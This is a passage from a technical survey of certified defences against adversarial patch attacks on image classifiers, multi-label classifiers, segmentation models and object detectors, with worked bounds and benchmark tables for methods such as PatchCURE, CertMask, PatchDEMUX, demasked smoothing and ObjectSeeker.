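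MSGreedyCutout trains vision transformers on masks chosen to cause errors, because random masks rarely hit the places where the model is weakest. Lyu and colleagues quote 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy for it on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Its certified accuracy is almost three points higher than that of PatchCleanser trained on random masks, and its clean accuracy is one and a half points lower.

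Adding masked copies to the training set has a deeper problem, which *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates with a constructed example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. But a certificate requires the model to classify every masked copy of an image correctly, so one mistake on an image's copies prevents certification just as a hundred would.

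A numerical version of the example has 200 images, half positive and half negative, with 100 masked copies of each. All 100 copies of one negative image are identical to one copy from each of 99 positive images, so the model must give all these copies the same label. Labelling them negative causes 99 mistakes, one on each of the 99 positive images, while labelling them positive causes 100 mistakes, all on the one negative image. ERM minimises mistakes, so it labels them negative and loses 99 certificates instead of one.

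Ahmadi and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Feige, Mansour and Schapire that still uses only ordinary training:

1. Give all masked copies of an image equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted number of mistakes.
3. Increase the weight of each copy that the model got wrong, then rescale so that every image keeps the same total weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and let all the resulting models vote.

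The rescaling matters most. An image with one stubborn copy ends up with nearly all its weight on that copy, while an image on which everything fails gets no extra influence. Let OPT be the smallest share of images with at least one wrong copy that any single model of the chosen type can achieve. With enough training data, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the vote's share is at most

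$$2\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon\quad\text{after}\quad T=\frac{32\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{rounds},$$

where $k$ is the number of copies per image and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated excess. The factor of 2 arises because a majority can be wrong on a copy when only half of the models are.

This is far from practical. For 666 copies and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula requires about 20,800 rounds, each of which trains a model that must then be run for every prediction. If the best possible model fails on 30% of images, the guarantee allows failure on 70%, which is worse than what PatchCleanser already achieves. The theorem also assumes that training finds the true minimum, which nobody can ensure for a large network. The reweighting idea is easy to reuse, however, and it explains why training on difficult masks can help even if the total number of mistakes rises.

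Ahmadi and colleagues also consider clustered failures. An average error of 1% may be harmless if spread over a drive, but dangerous if it falls on consecutive video frames. They add a second layer of reweighting, over groups of images, to keep the error low in every group. The uncertified speed-limit signs among the German traffic signs formed such a group.

### Running part of the network once

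PatchCleanser with 36 masks usually runs the classifier 36 times per image, but each mask whose prediction differs from the majority can require up to 36 more runs. An attacker can therefore slow the system down even without changing its answer. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal describe a variant with the same guarantee whose worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

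*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves computation by applying the masks inside the network. In the early layers, it allows attention only within small fixed groups of tokens, so a patch corrupts only the groups it touches. It runs these layers once, applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks to the resulting tokens, and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask. The proof works because the receptive field limits which tokens the patch can corrupt, and the masks are large enough to hide all of them.

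The main control is the layer at which the masks come in. With masks before the first layer, PatchCURE is PatchCleanser. With masks after the last of ViT-B's 12 attention layers, the repeated part is only an average and a simple classification step. Xiang, Wu and colleagues compared defences on unattacked ImageNet images, using one graphics processor and a 2% patch for the certificates:

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
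|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, more masks | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| ECViT (bands, transformer) | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |
| ViP (bands, transformer) | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
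| Smoothed ViT, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |

PatchCURE with masks after the last layer runs almost as fast as the undefended model and certifies more images than the band defences. PatchCleanser certifies 17 percentage points more but runs at about a ninetieth of the speed. PatchCleanser's figures here are slightly lower than in its own paper because Xiang, Wu and colleagues trained without the additional images used there.

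Moving the masks earlier mostly improves clean accuracy. The PatchCURE versions in the table use token groups two columns wide and as tall as the image, and their certified accuracy never exceeds 47.8%. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of these seven groups, so the masks have to hide at least two-sevenths of the tokens. With groups of 2 by 2 tokens, the patch can touch 4 of 49 groups, and a version with these groups and masks before the first layer reached 61.6% certified accuracy.

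Speeds are comparable only within one set of measurements. Smoothed ViT is about 240 times slower than the undefended ViT-B in this table, but 62 times slower in Salman and colleagues' timings. The two teams used different hardware and batch sizes.

The choice of data can matter as much as the architecture. Xiang, Wu and colleagues also tested the version with masks after layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Clean accuracy was similar, at 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 95.7% on SVHN, but certified accuracy was 70.3% and 33.8% respectively. As with traffic signs, a mask can hide the part of a digit that distinguishes it from other digits.

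### CertMask's single round

Lyu and colleagues presented CertMask at the AAAI conference in 2026 as a way to recover the right label with one round of masks instead of two. They place the masks so that at least $k$ of them hide any possible patch. A mask $M$ pixels wide hides a patch $p$ pixels wide if the patch's centre lies in the middle $M-p$ pixels of the mask. Laying these middle zones side by side covers every patch once. Making the grid $a$ times finer horizontally and $b$ times finer vertically covers every patch $k=ab$ times and, for an image $L$ pixels wide and tall, takes

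$$\left\lceil\frac{aL}{M-p}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{bL}{M-p}\right\rceil$$

masks. Masks that run over an edge continue on the opposite side.

If all copies receive the same label, CertMask returns it. If they disagree and exactly $k$ copies receive one label, CertMask returns that label, on the reasoning that those copies must be the ones that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

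The paper's four theorems concern the position and number of masks. None proves that this rule returns the right label under attack, and a worst-case patch defeats the rule. In the main ImageNet experiment, $k$ is 6, the patch is 32 pixels wide and the masks are 48 pixels wide, which makes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the model labels every masked copy of a clean photograph "dog". An attacker adds a patch that six masks hide, and the patch changes the label of exactly six other copies to "cat". The model now labels 1,170 copies "dog" and six "cat", so CertMask returns "cat". Finding such a patch for a particular network may be difficult, but a certificate has to rule it out.

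No better rule could recover the right label from the same list. A dog photograph and a cat photograph could have patches at two different positions that no single mask can hide together. For each photograph, only the masked copies that hide its patch are certain to get the right label, so in the worst case the two attackers can produce identical lists of labels. Any rule that uses only the list must then be wrong for one of the photographs. PatchCleanser's second mask removes the ambiguity, because some pair of masks hides both positions.

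A single round can prove only certified detection, the weaker guarantee that Minority Reports gives. One mask hiding each patch is enough for this guarantee, provided the model labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly.

CertMask's reported 75.5% certified accuracy therefore should not be compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1% for recovery, although Lyu and colleagues make that comparison. Single-round detection achieves similar accuracy on the same task, with 74.3% for Minority Reports and, according to Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 74.6% for ViP. Even as a detection result, the 75.5% holds only for a system that raises an alert when the copies disagree.

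Lyu and colleagues' tests suggest that hiding each patch several times does not help. With a 3% patch, certified accuracy fell from 78.6% at $k=1$ to 74.0% at $k=6$, as expected if the model has to give the right label under more distinct masks. Using the same grid six times gave the same accuracy as using it once, since identical copies receive identical labels.

The saving in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses 1,176 masks where PatchCleanser uses 36, and PatchCleanser never has more than 666 different copies to classify. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

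### Large pretrained and vision-language models

The models with patch certificates described so far are image classifiers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet. The largest transformer that Xiang, Wu and colleagues tested is ViT-L, with 24 attention layers. With masks after its last layer, it reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58 images per second. ViT-B with masks after layer 9 was nearly as accurate, ran at the same speed and used less than half the memory.

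*CertVLA* applies covering masks to robot-control models that combine images with text. Other certificates for vision-language models address small changes spread over the whole image instead of patches. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such certificates for image encoders and medical models, and calls certifying a complete system, from the image to the generated text, an open challenge.

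These certificates use randomised smoothing, with random noise added to every pixel. If the base model gives the winning answer with probability $p_A$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer cannot change for any alteration whose size is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, known as the $\ell_2$ norm.

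With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $R$ is 1.16. This covers changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, but not two. A 32-by-32 patch contains 3,072 colour values, and changing them all this much is a change of size 55. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, certifying that radius at 99.9% confidence would need noise with a standard deviation of about 14, which would obliterate the image. A certificate against small changes therefore gives practically no protection against a patch. A patch certificate also doesn't cover faint changes across the whole image.

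Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They average the features over noisy copies and prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, between the attacked image's averaged features and the clean image's features. If $\hat S$ measures how stable the original encoder is under noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound for an alteration of size $\epsilon$ is

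$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1 .$$

With $\hat S=0.95$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the similarity stays above 0.74. This bound can certify a label or an image search that depends only on cosine similarity, but not the sentences that a language model generates from the features, because a small change in the features can still change a word.

Smoothing a model that generates text requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups with the same meaning. The method adds noise to the image but not to the text prompt. The proof allows for sorting errors as long as the error rate is below one half. Smoothing normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image, and the paper's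 analysis cuts this by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

Fixed classes would also work with a vote over bands or PatchCleanser's masks, because the proofs need only a label for each copy. Grouping answers by meaning would not work there without changes. Seferis and colleagues' procedure compares each new answer with those it has already stored. If a stored answer came from a copy that contains the patch, it could change how the procedure groups answers from untouched copies. The patch would then affect votes that the proof assumes it cannot affect.

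## Multi-label classification and semantic segmentation

A multi-label classifier lists every kind of object it recognises in an image, and a semantic segmentation model gives every pixel a label. A patch can corrupt some of these outputs without affecting others. Trying to prove that the whole output stays correct would rarely succeed, because a street scene has hundreds of thousands of pixels and the proof would fail if even one could not be certified. The defences for both tasks therefore certify each output separately and report how many are certified.

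### A yes-or-no question for each label

In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) split multi-label classification into a yes-or-no question for each label, such as whether the image contains a dog. Any certified defence for single-label classifiers can then protect each answer. They chose PatchCleanser, which works with any base model, so one ordinary multi-label network can answer all the questions. For defences that need a special architecture, they propose a separate yes-or-no network for each label.

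With PatchCleanser, a label has a certificate if the base model answers its question correctly under every pair of masks. Three counts follow for each test image. $TP$ is the number of present labels with a certificate, which the system is sure to report. $FN$ is the number of present labels without one, which an attack might remove. $FP$ is the number of absent labels without one, which an attack might add. They give

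$$\text{certified precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{certified recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of reported labels that are present, and recall is the share of present labels that the system reports. Certified precision and certified recall are lower bounds under any allowed attack, because the calculation counts every label without a certificate as misclassified.

That assumption is often too harsh. The dog may be at risk only from a patch on the left of the image and the bicycle only from one on the right, and a single patch cannot be in both places. Consider an invented image of a person, a dog and a bicycle, with no car, and three possible patch positions:

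| Label | Patch on the left | Patch in the centre | Patch on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (present) | safe | safe | safe |
| Dog (present) | may disappear | safe | safe |
| Bicycle (present) | safe | safe | may disappear |
| Car (absent) | safe | may be added | safe |

Certifying each label separately protects only the person label. This gives $TP = 1$, $FN = 2$ and $FP = 1$, so certified recall is 1/3 and certified precision is 1/2. Checking each patch position in turn raises certified recall to 2/3, because a patch at any one position can affect at most one of the three present labels, leaving at least two correctly detected.

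To bound precision, Jacob and colleagues combine the worst patch position for missing labels with the worst position for added ones, which gives 2/(2+1), or 2/3. These positions differ here, so no real patch could lower precision that far. A patch on the left or right leaves precision at 1, and one in the centre leaves it at 3/4. The bound is valid but looser than it needs to be. It also guarantees only how many labels survive, not which ones, so the attacker can choose whether the dog or the bicycle survives.

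PatchCleanser provides the information about positions without extra runs of the model. Its proof relies only on the pairs of masks that include the one hiding the patch. If the answer for "dog" is right under one mask combined with each of the 36 masks, then "dog" is safe from every patch that the first mask hides. A wrong answer under a pair of masks rules out this guarantee for both masks.

This limits the gain for small objects. Suppose one mask hides the whole dog. The model will normally predict "no dog" whichever second mask is added, so every one of the 36 masks belongs to a failed pair. An attacker could exploit this by putting a patch far from the dog that makes the model predict "no dog" on every copy that shows the patch. The model would still predict "dog" on the copy that hides the patch, but PatchCleanser would discard that copy because adding the mask that covers the dog changes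 the prediction. Tracking positions therefore helps mainly with labels that the model still predicts under any one mask but misses under a few pairs.

### What PatchDEMUX certifies

Jacob and colleagues tested a vision transformer on MS-COCO (about 41,000 images and 80 labels) and Pascal VOC (about 5,000 images and 20 labels), with a patch covering 2% of the image. A multi-label network reports a label when its score passes a threshold, and lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over the range of recall, which starts at 25% in these tests.

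| Average precision | MS-COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, no attack | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8% | 54.9% |
| Certified, one patch position for all labels | 44.9% | 56.0% |

The certified average does not show how steeply certified precision falls as certified recall rises. On MS-COCO, certified precision is 95.7% at a certified recall of 25%, 56.0% at 50% and 26.4% at 75%. Small objects are one reason, as Jacob and colleagues point out, and the number of absent labels is another. An image with three of the 80 labels has 77 others that an attack might add. Even if 96% of those have certificates, about three do not, so certified precision cannot exceed 50%.

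The certified average on MS-COCO is 49.5% against an attacker who only wants to add false labels and 46.0% against one who only wants to remove true labels. Only the 44.9% figure holds regardless of the attacker's goal. Training on masks chosen to cause errors raised the certified figures for MS-COCO by 6 to 7 points. Jacob and colleagues did not use this training for Pascal VOC.

Each run of the network on a masked copy of the image produces predictions for all 80 labels, so 80 labels take less than 80 times as long as one. The median MS-COCO image took 5.7 seconds, against 1.5 seconds for PatchCleanser on one label and 0.03 seconds for the undefended network. With more labels, at least one is more likely to trigger PatchCleanser's slow second round. Using 16 masks instead of 36 cut the time to 1.9 seconds and lowered clean and certified average precision by at most 2 points each.

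An earlier multi-label certificate, *MultiGuard* (2022), guarantees that a certain number of true labels stay among the predicted labels. It covers only changes with a small $\ell_2$ norm, not patches.

### Collective certificates

The argument about positions is an instance of a collective certificate, which bounds how many outputs an attacker can change at once with a single altered input. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, set out the general form. Let $H_n$ be a set of attacked inputs for which output $n$ provably stays the same. Then

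$$\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\sum_n \mathbf{1}[x'\in H_n]\;\ge\;\sum_n\,\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\mathbf{1}[x'\in H_n].$$

On the left side, the attacker must pick one input $x'$ for all the outputs, while the right side allows a different input for each output, which no real attacker can use. Both sides are valid lower bounds on the number of safe outputs, and the left one is never worse.

A collective certificate improves on certifying each output separately only if the outputs have different weak points. Many certificates give only the largest total change that an output withstands. In that case, a single attack of maximum size defeats every output that any attack could defeat, so the collective certificate guarantees no more than the separate ones. A useful collective certificate therefore has to record where each output is vulnerable.

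The gain can be very large when each output depends on a small part of the input. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, studied models that label each node of a graph using only nearby nodes. An attacker with a limited number of changes has to divide them among neighbourhoods. On the Citeseer dataset, accounting for this raised the average number of certifiable changes from 7 to 351. They had to solve an optimisation problem to find the attacker's best division, but for a single patch, checking each position is enough.

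Collective certificates also exist for poisoned training data, where the attacker must use one set of corrupted examples against all test inputs. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) each derive one.

### Segmentation by filling in the gaps

A patch can disturb a segmentation far beyond its edges. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a patch that makes a driving model mislabel pixels it does not cover. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) require every certified pixel to keep its original label wherever the patch is, so a pixel under the patch must get the label of the object behind it.

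This makes masking harder than in classification, because a masked copy must still yield a label for every hidden pixel. The method of Yatsura and colleagues, called demasked smoothing, fills in the hidden parts first. For recovery it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the patch, and make five copies. One copy shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the next shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each hides everything else.
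2. Fill the hidden columns of each copy with an inpainting model, which generates plausible content from the visible parts.
3. Run an ordinary segmentation model on each completed copy.
4. Give each pixel the label that most of the five copies gave it.

The proof applies the voting argument to each pixel separately. A patch touches at most two neighbouring columns, and each column is visible in only one copy, so the patch can influence at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel, at least three still give the same label under attack, which is a majority. In general, if a patch can influence $T$ copies, the method needs at least $2T+1$ copies.

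Demasked smoothing spreads the visible columns across the image, so the inpainting model has visible pixels to work from in every region. Yatsura and colleagues also tried the single visible band of derandomised smoothing on 200 images from ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. They measured the mean overlap, which is the area where the prediction and the truth coincide divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. Demasked smoothing reached 19.1%, a single band with inpainting 9.1%, and a single band with the rest of the image left black 0.4%.

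For detection, each copy hides one vertical strip, and together the strips form a set of covering masks. The system returns the ordinary segmentation of the whole image and raises an alert on every pixel where the segmentation of any filled-in copy differs. A pixel with no alert on the clean image is certified, for the same reason as in Minority Reports.

The main results are for ADE20K with BEiT-B, a transformer that needed no special training. Recall is again the share of a class's true pixels that get the right label. "Large classes", such as road, building and sky, fill more than a fifth of the image on average when they appear.

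| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap without attack | 53.1% | 24.9% |
| Pixels certified and correct | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Certified recall, average of all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |

The undefended model also has a mean overlap of 53.1%, so recovery halves segmentation quality even without an attack, although it defends against a patch only half the size. Detection raises false alerts on about 20% of correctly labelled pixels. Xiang and colleagues noted in their survey that the published clean results do not count these as errors, which is why detection appears not to reduce clean performance. Counting them would lower clean pixel accuracy to 63.6%, the same as the certified figure, because a pixel is certified exactly when detection raises no alert for it on the clean image.

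When the hidden strips were left black instead of inpainted, a second transformer's certified share fell from 62.9% to 21.2% for detection and from 47.1% to 18.6% for recovery. The ADE20K tests took about 11 seconds of GPU time per image for recovery and 18 for detection.

As with other voting defences, a user can check a recovery certificate on a received image, but a patch in that image may already have broken some of the agreement among votes. To estimate how many certificates would remain, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once, which takes nine copies of each image. A pixel that passes also has a one-patch certificate on every version of the image that already contains one patch. With patches covering only 0.1% of the image, 42.0% of ADE20K pixels passed.

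Yatsura and colleagues certify each pixel independently, so a collective count could improve their figures without running any model again. Suppose a pixel gets the right label from four copies and a wrong one from the third. It has no certificate, but a patch that touches the third copy and one of its neighbours can spoil only one right vote. The pixel is therefore safe when the patch touches either of those two pairs, out of five possible pairs of neighbouring copies. Now suppose 46% of pixels are unanimous and correct, and another 20% have one wrong copy, spread evenly over the five. Wherever the patch is, two-fifths of the second group keep the right label, so the guaranteed share rises from 46% to 54%.

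### Which pixels keep their guarantee

A segmentation can be useless even when a high share of its pixels is certified. The single band with black surroundings had a mean overlap of 0.4%, yet 28.0% of its pixels were certified and correct. Yatsura and colleagues explain that the model tends to label black areas as wall. That label is often right in indoor scenes, and no patch changes it.

The gap between large classes and the average class matters more in practice. Some of it is unavoidable. On a square image, a square patch covering 0.5% of the area is about 7% as wide as the image, which is enough to hide a distant pedestrian completely, and no system can then detect whether the pedestrian is there.

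The recovery masks, however, lose objects that no patch of this size could hide. Each copy hides four of every five columns. An object up to three patch widths across touches at most four neighbouring columns, so at least one copy shows none of it. Its pixels can then get a unanimous vote only if the inpainting model happens to restore it. For a 0.5% patch, this affects any object narrower than about 21% of the image's width, however tall, which usually includes pedestrians, poles and signs. The detection masks hide one strip at a time, so they lose fewer objects, but an object that fits inside a strip is likely to cause false alerts.

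A certificate for 46% of the pixels may therefore cover the road and the sky but leave out the person crossing. Certified recall for each class reveals this omission, unlike the overall share of certified pixels, but it doesn't limit false additions, such as a pedestrian predicted on an empty road. Mean overlap penalises those, but a certified version of it is almost worthless for small classes. For example, a pedestrian might fill 1% of the image, with half of those pixels certified, while uncertified pixels elsewhere make up another 50% of the image. An attacker might get all of the uncertified pixels elsewhere labelled "pedestrian", so the guaranteed overlap is only 0.5/51, or about 1%.

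A more useful guarantee would start from the pixels that matter. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) computes the worst-case accuracy on any chosen set of pixels, although only for small changes in $\ell_2$ norm. It builds networks whose output cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so an attacker has to divide a limited output change among the pixels. If flipping any one pixel's label takes an attack of size 0.05, an attack of size 0.1 can flip at most four, because the squares of the sizes add up. Certifying each pixel separately would count all the chosen pixels as lost, because an attack of size 0.1 is large enough to flip any one of them.

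They applied this to images from inside the bowel, where the model marks polyps and a missed polyp can harm the patient. For attacks of size 0.1, a tenth of the size needed to change one colour value from 0 to 1, they could guarantee only that the model misses no more than 61.2% of polyp pixels. For street scenes and attacks of the same size, they certified 81.8% of all pixels. The two figures are not directly comparable because the networks and data differ, but a doctor would need the limit on missed polyp pixels.

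Demasked smoothing allows the same kind of calculation for patches. For each patch position, one would count the pedestrian pixels that provably keep their label, then take the lowest count. Yatsura and colleagues' certified recall is similar, but it averages over a dataset, so a few large pedestrians can make up for many small ones that have no protection.

There appears to be no new patch certificate for segmentation from 2025 or 2026, but recent work addresses other changes to the image. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for large segmentation networks. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies face segmentations against changes in an image's meaningful features. On one face dataset, it reached a certified mean overlap of 57.4%, compared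 with 5.4% using ordinary random noise at the same noise level. As the ordinary noise increased, the eyes, brows and lips lost their certificates first.

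## Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score, and drops boxes whose score is below a threshold. The usual test counts a box as correct if its label is right and the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. An attacker can make the detector miss an object (a hiding attack) or report one that is not there (a creating attack). *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes earlier attacks in which people hid from detectors by wearing a printed T-shirt, and others in which a patch hid objects it did not touch.

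### Why a vote over boxes fails

Voting over parts needs a fixed set of possible answers. Segmentation can hold one vote per pixel and multi-label classification one per label, but a detector has no such list, because the number of boxes varies and their edges can lie anywhere. Two copies of an image may both yield a box for the same dog, but if one copy shows only the head, the two boxes will hardly match. The defence therefore has to decide which boxes belong together before it can count votes, and some of those boxes come from copies that contain the patch. Grouping a language model's answers by meaning presents the same difficulty.

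Most parts of an image also contain no evidence about a given object. In an image 224 pixels wide, a dog 40 pixels wide appears in only 64 of the 224 bands that are 25 pixels wide. The other 160 bands don't contain any of the dog, so a majority vote would miss it even without an attack.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, so a defence can add one without removing another. This lets it keep the boxes from every copy of the image, and an object stays on the list as long as the detector finds it in one copy where the patch is hidden. PatchCleanser can output only one label, so it needs the right label on all 666 of its masked copies.

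Keeping boxes from every copy of the image also lets in false boxes, since the attacker needs to produce one in only a single copy that shows the patch. Requiring the copies to agree would keep false boxes out, but the attacker could then remove a true box by preventing its detection in one copy. The existing proofs therefore cover only attacks that hide objects.

Creating attacks are also harder to define. If the attacker fills the patch with a photograph of a car, a good detector should probably report a car. Xiang and Mittal accept a wrongly labelled box around the patch, arguing that a patch has no correct label. They treat hiding attacks as more urgent because a vehicle that mistakes a car for a pedestrian can still stop. They suggest countering creating attacks by classifying the contents of each box again with a robust classifier and dropping boxes that contain only background, which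 they describe as an empirical defence.

### DetectorGuard

DetectorGuard, the first certified patch defence for detectors, runs an ordinary detector alongside a robust checker. The checker uses BagNet with receptive fields 33 pixels wide and sets negative scores to zero. It classifies every window of 8 by 8 grid positions, then discards the class labels and keeps a map of where it found strong evidence of an object. If the map contains a dense cluster of evidence that no box covers, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes unchanged.

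The proof is a form of certified detection. At worst, a patch can reduce the evidence it touches to zero. If a dense cluster would still remain inside the object's true box for every patch position, then either some predicted box covers part of the object or the system raises an alert, so the attacker cannot hide the object silently.

A box with no evidence beneath it causes no alert, so the checker can miss many objects without harming the results on clean images. Xiang and Mittal therefore set the checker to report only strong evidence. Average precision fell by less than one percentage point on each dataset, even though they counted every object in an image with a false alert as missed.

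Few objects receive certificates in the cautious setting. With the YOLOv4 detector and a 32-by-32-pixel patch on the object, certified recall (the share of all objects that have a certificate) was 7.5% on Pascal VOC, 1.9% on MS-COCO and 2.1% on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes photographed from a car.

### How ObjectSeeker works

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, dropped the robust classifier and relied on an ordinary detector throughout. Their system needs no special training and gives no alerts. It works in five steps:

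1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at even distances across the image. For each line, make one copy with everything on one side blank and another with everything on the other side blank.
2. Run the detector on the original image and on each copy, with a stricter confidence threshold for the copies.
3. Remove a box found on a copy if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than a share $\tau$ of it. The default is $\tau=0.6$.
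4. Group the remaining boxes from the copies by class and overlap, and merge each group into one box that covers all of its members.
5. Return the merged boxes together with all the boxes from the original image.

The 60 lines give 120 masked copies, so the detector runs 121 times, including once on the original image. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues call the two sides of a line "halves", although most lines divide the image unequally.

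Steps 3 and 4 remove duplicates. Without an attack, the detector may find the same motorcycle, whole or in part, on dozens of copies of the image. Returning all the boxes would make precision very low. With the two steps, the YOLOR detector's average precision on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 92.9% on Pascal VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on MS-COCO.

ObjectSeeker's masks do not depend on the patch's size or shape. Any line that misses the patch has the whole patch on one side, so the copy of the image with that side blanked out contains none of the patch. Users can therefore calculate certificates for several patch sizes without changing the system, which they cannot do with PatchCleanser. Each certificate must still state a size, because no defence can certify against a patch of unlimited size.

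### The bound, with an example

Let $b_{gt}$ be the object's true box, and let $b_m$ be a box of the right class that the detector finds on a copy of the image in which the patch is hidden. The attacker cannot alter $b_m$, because that copy is the same with and without the attack. But the attacker may control every box on the original image and use one of them to remove $b_m$ in step 3.

To remove $b_m$, a box $b'$ from the original image must cover more than $\tau|b_m|$ of it, where the bars stand for area. In the worst case, $b'$ covers all the parts of $b_m$ that lie outside the object, written $|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|$. The rest of the overlap must lie on the object, so

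$$\frac{|b'\cap b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}\;>\;\frac{\tau|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}.$$

If step 3 does not remove $b_m$, it covers at least this share of the object, and merging in step 4 can only add area. The final list therefore contains a box of the correct class that covers at least this share, whatever the attacker does. An object has a certificate if, for every allowed patch position, some copy that hides the patch yields a box for which this share is above a chosen threshold $T$.

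For example, in an image of 620 by 620 pixels, the lines are 20 pixels apart, and a patch covering 1% of the image measures 62 by 62 pixels. Suppose a bus fills a 200 by 200 pixel square from column 200 to column 399, and the patch sits on it from column 300 to column 361. The line at column 300 gives a copy that shows only the columns to its left, including the left half of the bus.

Suppose the detector recognises the bus in that copy and draws a box 110 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, which extends 10 pixels beyond the front of the bus. The box has an area of 22,000 pixels, of which 2,000 lie outside the bus. The bound is

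$$\frac{0.6\times 22{,}000-2{,}000}{40{,}000}=\frac{11{,}200}{40{,}000}=0.28.$$

An attacker who places the patch at this position cannot prevent the system from returning a "bus" box that covers at least 28% of the bus. Certifying the bus against a patch anywhere requires checking 559 × 559 = 312,481 positions, but every check uses the same 120 masked copies, so the detector doesn't need to run again.

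Some copy usually shows the whole object and hides the patch if the patch is beside the object, but if the patch lies on the middle of the object, as it does here, every copy that hides it also hides a large part of the object. In the example, the other three useful copies show at most 60 of the bus's 200 rows or 20 of its 200 columns, so the certificate depends on whether the detector can recognise a bus from such a slice.

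### What the certificate promises

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues set $T=0$ for their main results, so a certificate guarantees only that a box of the right class covers some part of the object. With $\tau=0.6$, the bound is positive whenever more than 40% of $b_m$ lies on the object, however small the box is. A 20-by-20-pixel box inside the bus would be enough, although it guarantees coverage of only 0.6% of the bus. Even a perfect masked box can guarantee no more than 60%, because an attacker can replace it with a box that covers little more than that.

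The definition also sets no upper limit on a box's size. If the attacker can make the detector return a "bus" box covering the entire original image, step 3 removes the accurate "bus" boxes as duplicates. The output no longer shows where the bus is, but the certificate still holds because the large box covers all of the bus.

One large box can satisfy the certificates of several objects at once, so ten pedestrians may all have certificates while the system returns a single "person" box around all of them. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues suggest that $T=0$ could be good enough for counting objects, but the certificate does not protect the count.

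They acknowledge the problem of oversized boxes and show that, under this definition, recovering from an attack differs little from detecting one. A system that raises alerts, such as DetectorGuard, could respond to each suspected attack by returning one image-sized box for every class. It would then always give an answer and formally meet the recovery condition, but its output would be no more useful than the alert. ObjectSeeker often gives better boxes in practice, but its certificate doesn't guarantee them.

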